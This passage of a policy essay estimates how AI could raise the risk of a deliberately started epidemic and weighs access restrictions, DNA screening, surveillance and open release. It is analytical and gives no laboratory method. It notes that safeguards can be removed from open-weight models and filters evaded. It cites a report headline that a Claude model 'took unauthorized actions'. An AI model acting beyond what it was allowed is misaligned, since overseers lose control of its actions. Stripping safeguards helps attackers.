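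Experts and forecasters gave much higher figures in the survey, and some of their answers implied a rate of one in a thousand. Righetti gave the survey less weight because those respondents might have misunderstood the question. In the model, the rate is highest for people with doctorates because they are more aware of the option and more likely to expect success. Righetti gives the example of Bruce Ivins, the suspected anthrax mailer.

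Several of the model's rates look too high by the report's own reasoning. The main text gives the rate of assassination plots, which serves as a rough guide to the rate of attempts at an epidemic, as 32 per 400 million people per year. The appendix's figure of one per 400 million is correct, because 32 plots in about 80 years among an average of 175 million American adults is about 0.002 per million per year. Righetti also thinks attempts at an epidemic are probably more than ten times rarer than mass shootings, but the model's rate for science graduates, 0.03 per million, is twice the American rate of public mass shootings.

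If the model's rates applied to everyone in the three groups, not only to those able to succeed, about 2.6 people a year would spend at least a month trying to start an epidemic. That would be about 80 people in 30 years, whereas the database contains 13 individual cases involving any pathogen over a similar period.

Righetti replies that most attempts never become public. The United States has had about eight publicly known ricin incidents this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year there intend to use the poison. If so, at least 29 in every 30 cases are missing from the public record. Something similar could be true of viruses, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies can check.

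The appendix estimates an overall rate of one in a billion, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. The overall rate is one-thirtieth of the model's rate for science graduates. If everyone had the appendix's rate, the yearly probability of an epidemic would be about 0.003 percent without AI and 0.03 percent with it.

### Separating ability from motive

Righetti's main estimate is that AI would raise the number of people able to carry out such an attack from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.05 percent. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year on average, though nearly every year would have no deaths and a rare epidemic would kill millions. If AI also helped to identify more dangerous viruses, the yearly probability would be 1.3 percent and expected deaths would be 52,000 a year.

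The headline figures combine greater ability with the assumed increase in attempts. The summary table's values can be multiplied out to separate the two.

| Expected yearly attempts by able people | Without AI | With AI, same motive | With AI, novices try twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 0.0060 | 0.0121 | 0.0121 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 0.0020 | 0.0218 | 0.0436 |
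| Others | 0.0007 | 0.0066 | 0.0132 |
| All | 0.0087 | 0.0404 | 0.0688 |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic | 0.17% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

Greater ability alone would make an epidemic 4.7 times as likely. If AI gave no practical help but novices tried twice as often, the probability would rise only from 0.17 to 0.23 percent, because few of them could succeed. With both changes, an epidemic would be eight times as likely. The effects reinforce each other because an extra attempt is much more dangerous when the person making it can succeed.

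These products differ from Righetti's headline figures because Righetti drew each input at random from a range 100,000 times and reported the middle result. When the ranges are lopsided, the middle result can differ from the product of the central values. The report also gives different values elsewhere, with operational success for the two less trained groups at 26 percent instead of 33 and, in one place, laboratory success for the least trained at 0.05 percent instead of 0.1. With those values, multiplying gives about 98,000 able people and a probability of 0.16 percent without AI, close to the headline figures.

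The proportional increase is more reliable than the absolute risk. If every attempt rate were 30 times lower, the risk with and without AI would also be 30 times lower, but greater ability would still multiply the risk by 4.7. However, the ratio depends on which group is most willing. Without AI, people with doctorates account for about 70 percent of the risk, although they are 13 percent of those with the ability.

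Amodei expects the opposite pattern, with skilled people the least willing to attack. If we swap the rates for people with doctorates and people with the least training, greater ability alone raises the yearly probability tenfold, from 0.44 to 4.4 percent. The evidence on who commits political violence is too mixed to rule out either pattern.

Righetti's model can't show whether means or motive is the limit, because its attempt rates are assumptions. Those rates would have to be about 140 times lower to keep the yearly probability below one in 10,000 after AI passes both tests, so anyone who thinks motive protects us has to defend rates that low. The case that means are the limit requires evidence that AI can raise laboratory success by as much as the model assumes, and Hong and colleagues found no sign of this in the AI models of mid-2025.

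### What other forecasters estimated

Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) to review the model and supply their own values. Their median estimates were somewhat lower than Righetti's, with a yearly probability of an epidemic of 0.1 percent without AI and 0.6 percent with it, and 2,000 and 8,000 expected deaths. The reviewers had read Righetti's draft and may have anchored on its numbers, so their agreement with Righetti is weaker evidence for the estimates. They also disagreed with each other so much that some of their 90 percent ranges didn't overlap.

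In their comments, some reviewers thought people with technical degrees would be less likely to turn to violence, while others thought scientists' personalities or recent cuts to research funding might make them more likely to. One could not imagine an AI model solving the technical problems for a lone actor, and another expected AI to have an even stronger effect than the other reviewers did. Three considered or commented on raising the attempt rates in the AI scenario, but at least one decided this was too speculative. Without that increase, Righetti's own values give 0.8 percent, which is close to the reviewers' 0.6 percent.

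In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. In the resulting paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median specialist put the risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test.

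This fivefold increase is close to the one that greater ability alone produces in Righetti's model. The absolute figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey's death threshold was ten times higher, which should lower its estimate, and it also covered laboratory accidents and every kind of attacker, which should raise it. The survey isn't independent support for the model, because Righetti used answers from it to set some of the inputs.

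The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* later compared the forecasters' predictions for Hong and colleagues' trial with the results. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet-only group and 27 percent of AI users would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were about 7 and 5 percent. Superforecasters came closer than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After learning the results, most respondents slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. A small revision seems reasonable, since the trial showed that they had overrated the AI models of 2025 but did not show how good the models of 2028 would be.

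### Objections to the numbers

Sceptics object that multiplying guesses makes them look like measurements, and that even decades without an attack would not show whether the yearly risk is 0.15 or 0.015 percent. Righetti accepts that some of this uncertainty can't be removed, and estimates the risk without AI at 0.02 to 1.4 percent. That range may be too narrow, because the attempt rate in the appendix implies a risk well below 0.02 percent.

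Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox, whom GovAI cites, objected to this way of assessing terrorism for a different reason. Terrorists respond to what defenders do, so their behaviour can't be treated like the failure rate of a machine. For example, a would-be attacker who hears that AI has made viruses easy to make may start trying, while one who hears that companies watch for requests for help with this may use guns instead. Righetti allows for the first response by doubling two of the attempt rates, but the doubling is a guess.

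Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also understate the risk if the steps are treated as independent, as they were in Mueller's calculation for nuclear terrorism. Righetti allowed for this by raising the operational success rate, because someone who has mastered the laboratory work is probably unusually capable and determined.

The case for using numbers anyway is that people who refuse to give them still have to make the same decisions. A company that releases a model without safeguards is acting as if the risk is small, even if nobody has estimated it. Writing down the factors also shows which disagreements matter most. Another trial can reduce the uncertainty about laboratory success, as Hong and colleagues' trial did, but no experiment can settle which attempt rate is right, and the rates differ by a factor of 30 or more between parts of the same report.

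## What each view implies for limiting access

Companies and governments have to decide who may use dangerous tools before anyone knows how many people would misuse them. The table sorts the main measures by the factor they change and shows how useful each would be under each view.

| Measures | What they change | If means are the limit | If motive is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA order screening, model safeguards, staged access | Fewer able actors | Worth a lot while attackers have no other source | Worth little, because hardly anyone would misuse the access |
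| Prevention, treatment, deterrence | Less motive | Worth little, because many willing people remain | Worth a lot if they keep a rare motive from spreading |
| Patching, disease surveillance, vaccines | Less damage | Worth a lot | Still useful against accidents, natural outbreaks and ordinary crime |

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Bostrom suggests going further by having a few closely monitored companies provide DNA as a service, rather than letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. These measures block a physical step, which an AI model can't complete by giving advice.

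In Righetti's model, the yearly probability of an epidemic is 0.8 percent if AI helps attackers but motive does not increase. Screening that stopped half of the people who would otherwise succeed would cut that to 0.4 percent and save 10,000 lives a year on average. If would-be attackers were a thousand times rarer than Righetti assumes, the same screening would save ten lives a year. US transport officials value each death prevented at $13 million, so saving ten lives would still justify spending $130 million a year.

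Model safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters that block them. They can prevent only the harm that the model would have added, which was probably small for laboratory work in mid-2025, judging by Hong and colleagues' trial. Safeguards mostly burden honest users. If one user in 10 million is planning an attack, and a filter wrongly blocks one honest user in 1,000, it will block about 10,000 honest users for every one who is planning an attack.

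Developers can reduce the burden of these limits on legitimate users by giving verified professionals fewer filters, or by staged access, which means releasing a model to selected users before the public. Both make sense if skilled people are the least willing to attack, as Amodei believes. But Bruce Ivins, the suspected anthrax mailer, would probably have qualified as a verified professional.

Different measures against motive work on different people. Punishment can deter governments and ransomware gangs, but not someone who expects to die. Mentally disturbed people carried out many of the vehicle attacks, so better psychiatric treatment might prevent some such attacks. It would probably do less to prevent catastrophic misuse as long as the weapons take months of disciplined work to make. If motive is the limit, stopping a new method from becoming fashionable may matter most. If pathogens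 caught on as vehicle attacks did, the same twelvefold rise in attempts would raise the risk as much as a twelvefold rise in the number of people able to carry out such an attack.

Measures that reduce damage don't require anyone to identify the attacker. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures. Cleaning indoor air reduces infections whether a germ came from an attacker, a laboratory or an animal, so it could be worth paying for even if nobody attacked.

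### Deciding without knowing which view is right

Let p be the probability that means are the limit. A restriction is worth having if:

p × H₁ + (1 − p) × H₂ > C

H₁ is the harm that limiting access prevents if a lack of means is what limits catastrophic misuse, H₂ is the harm it prevents if a lack of motive is, and C represents the downsides of limiting access.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that limiting access to a new AI model costs honest users $1 billion a year in lost benefits. Suppose also that it prevents 1,000 expected deaths a year if means are the limit on misuse, but only one if motive is the limit. Each death counts as a $13 million loss in the table.

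| Billions of dollars a year | Means are the limit | Motive is the limit | 20% means, 80% motive | 5% means, 95% motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 13 | 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Cost | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Net benefit | 12 | −0.99 | 1.6 | −0.3 |

The restriction is worthwhile if the probability that wider access makes catastrophic misuse more likely is above about 7.6 percent. Someone who is 80 percent sure that motive is the limit should therefore support it, because wrongly leaving access open would do much more harm than an unnecessary restriction. Someone who is 95 percent sure should oppose it, because the remaining 5 percent is below the threshold.

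The threshold rises to 38 percent if the restriction costs $5 billion a year, or if it still costs $1 billion but prevents only a fifth as many deaths because attackers can easily get around it. The cost could be very high if the restriction also shuts out defenders. A hospital that can't use a model to find flaws in its software may still have those flaws when a criminal looks for them.

This kind of calculation is easy to abuse, because a big enough imaginary disaster would justify restricting anything. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argue that governments need a stronger justification for acting against harm that hasn't happened yet. They require a stronger one still if a less restrictive measure would work, or if the burden falls on people other than the attackers. The value given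 to H₁ in the formula therefore needs evidence as much as the value given to p does.

A developer that limits access to a model can widen it later, but it can't recall the model's weights (its trained parameters) once people have downloaded them. If better evidence is likely to arrive soon, this is a reason to start with limited access even when the formula gives a close result.

### Surveillance and its recruits

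In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe point out that halving the apocalyptic residual wouldn't halve the risk from something like easy nukes, because in many cases a single remaining person could devastate civilization.

Reducing motive does little to lower the chance of at least one attack when many people are willing and able to carry one out. If ten attacks are expected in a decade, halving that number still leaves at least one almost certain. But halving 0.1 expected attacks nearly halves the chance of one, so reducing motive is most useful before a dangerous tool spreads.

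Bostrom and van der Merwe describe a "high-tech panopticon" for a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, computers would interpret the recordings, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. They expect that after the loss of a few cities, the public would support jailing 100 innocent people for every real plotter. They acknowledge that such a system could protect despots, and that even building one without switching it on would be risky. They take no position on whether its benefits would outweigh its dangers, and suggest that governments begin with narrower measures, such as licensing for some biological work and stronger powers to verify the treaty against biological weapons.

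The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that surveillance could make the problem worse. He argues that repression radicalizes people, so a state that watches everyone may create more of the attackers it fears and then respond with more surveillance. He would rather reduce the remaining risk by deradicalizing people and opposing totalitarian movements.

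Ćirković's main example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A fictional character is weak evidence about how often this happens. Whether surveillance reduces attacks depends on how many plotters it creates as well as how many it catches. If it caught 90 percent of plotters, it would still reduce attacks unless it multiplied the number of plotters by ten or more. If it caught only 20 percent, a 25 percent increase in plotters would cancel the benefit. His objection is therefore strongest against surveillance that is intrusive but ineffective, and much weaker against background checks for the staff of a few laboratories.

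### The case for open access

Defenders need the same tools as attackers. For years, free programs have searched for software flaws far faster than people can, and Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these programs gave defenders the advantage because defenders had better access to their own systems. They also recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

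Researchers need access too. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that several kinds of safety research require a model's weights, and that filters can make some studies impossible. Hong and colleagues' trial, for example, used models without the usual filters. A hospital can also run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' data to the developer.

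The argument that wider access helps defenders is stronger for software than for biology. A company can usually fix a flaw it finds in its program, but a scientist who finds a weakness in the immune system has no similar way to correct it. Even in software, the transition can be rough. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites in the early years of the internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today. Free tools help those organizations only if they have someone to use them.

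Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues also propose a test of marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds beyond that posed by closed models or existing technology. An analyst has to identify the attack and who might carry it out, establish the existing risk and defences, show what the open model adds, estimate how easily defenders could adapt, and state any remaining uncertainty. They applied the test to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. In biology, for instance, language models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was already on the internet.

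Open models don't always pass this test. They let unskilled people make fake sexual images of particular individuals more easily than older tools did. Many people evidently wanted such images, so making them easier to produce has already done a lot of harm to real people. In early 2024, the paper reported no known evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to automate searches for software flaws. By the autumn of 2026, attackers were using cheap open-weight models to break into real systems, so the test's results can become outdated within a few years.

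The test is sensible for common crimes, because evidence of added harm appears quickly. It is harder to apply to catastrophes, since the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. It can also miss gradual change if evaluators compare each new model only with the previous one. If ten releases each raised an attacker's chance of success by a fifth, success would become about six times as likely, even though each increase might look too small to matter.

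### What AI developers do now

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing the release of others, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organizations early access to a model very good at finding software flaws, so they could fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools. Kapoor and Narayanan consider such efforts important but insufficient, because many of the most vulnerable organizations lack the capacity to defend themselves.

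Anthropic went further in November, pausing the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the aim is to let safety and security measures keep pace with development. Separately, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and secure model weights, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Securing the weights limits misuse because a thief could run a stolen model without the company's filters.

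Dario Amodei defends this approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. That is true of a single model, but if a rival sells an equally capable one with weaker filters, attackers can use that instead, and Anthropic's pause will prevent little harm. Amodei himself says that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

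Anthropic's own safety policy contains a version of this objection. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argues that if it stopped alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Pausing only general release avoids part of the first problem, since the company can continue its research. But the company still loses sales, and more customers may turn to rivals the longer the pause lasts.

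### How long a restriction can last

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Users can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, as *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes, and some developers include none. Users also find ways around the filters on closed models.

Suppose an open model as capable as the restricted one in the decision table appears after six months. If means are the limit, the restriction will have prevented about 500 expected deaths by then. Continuing it would still cost honest users money but would prevent almost no further deaths, so the developer should lift it. Screening DNA orders would remain useful, because someone with perfect instructions still needs the DNA. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose strong controls on AI models, support better screening of such orders and tracking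 of dangerous materials. These measures also limit access, so part of their disagreement with supporters of model restrictions is about which step to restrict.

The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do with it. In six months, a software company can find and fix many flaws and send the fixes to its customers before attackers get the same tool. But that is not long enough to refit the ventilation of a country's schools and offices, or to develop a vaccine against an unknown virus and give it to everyone. Restricting models therefore gives the least protection against the attacks that could kill the most people, unless governments start on those defences well before a dangerous model exists.

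In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They argue that resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, is "the most neglected component today" among defences and should become central. Kapoor and Narayanan see no bottleneck for AI comparable to the scarce material needed for nuclear bombs. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat a policy of keeping models scarce.

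Resilience requires many more people to act than restriction does, though. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it needs new laws, funding and cooperation between agencies, and that the US government is not known for doing these things well. A handful of companies can restrict a model within days. Slow governments are therefore a reason to restrict models for longer, but if nobody improves the defences in the meantime, the restriction will only postpone the harm.
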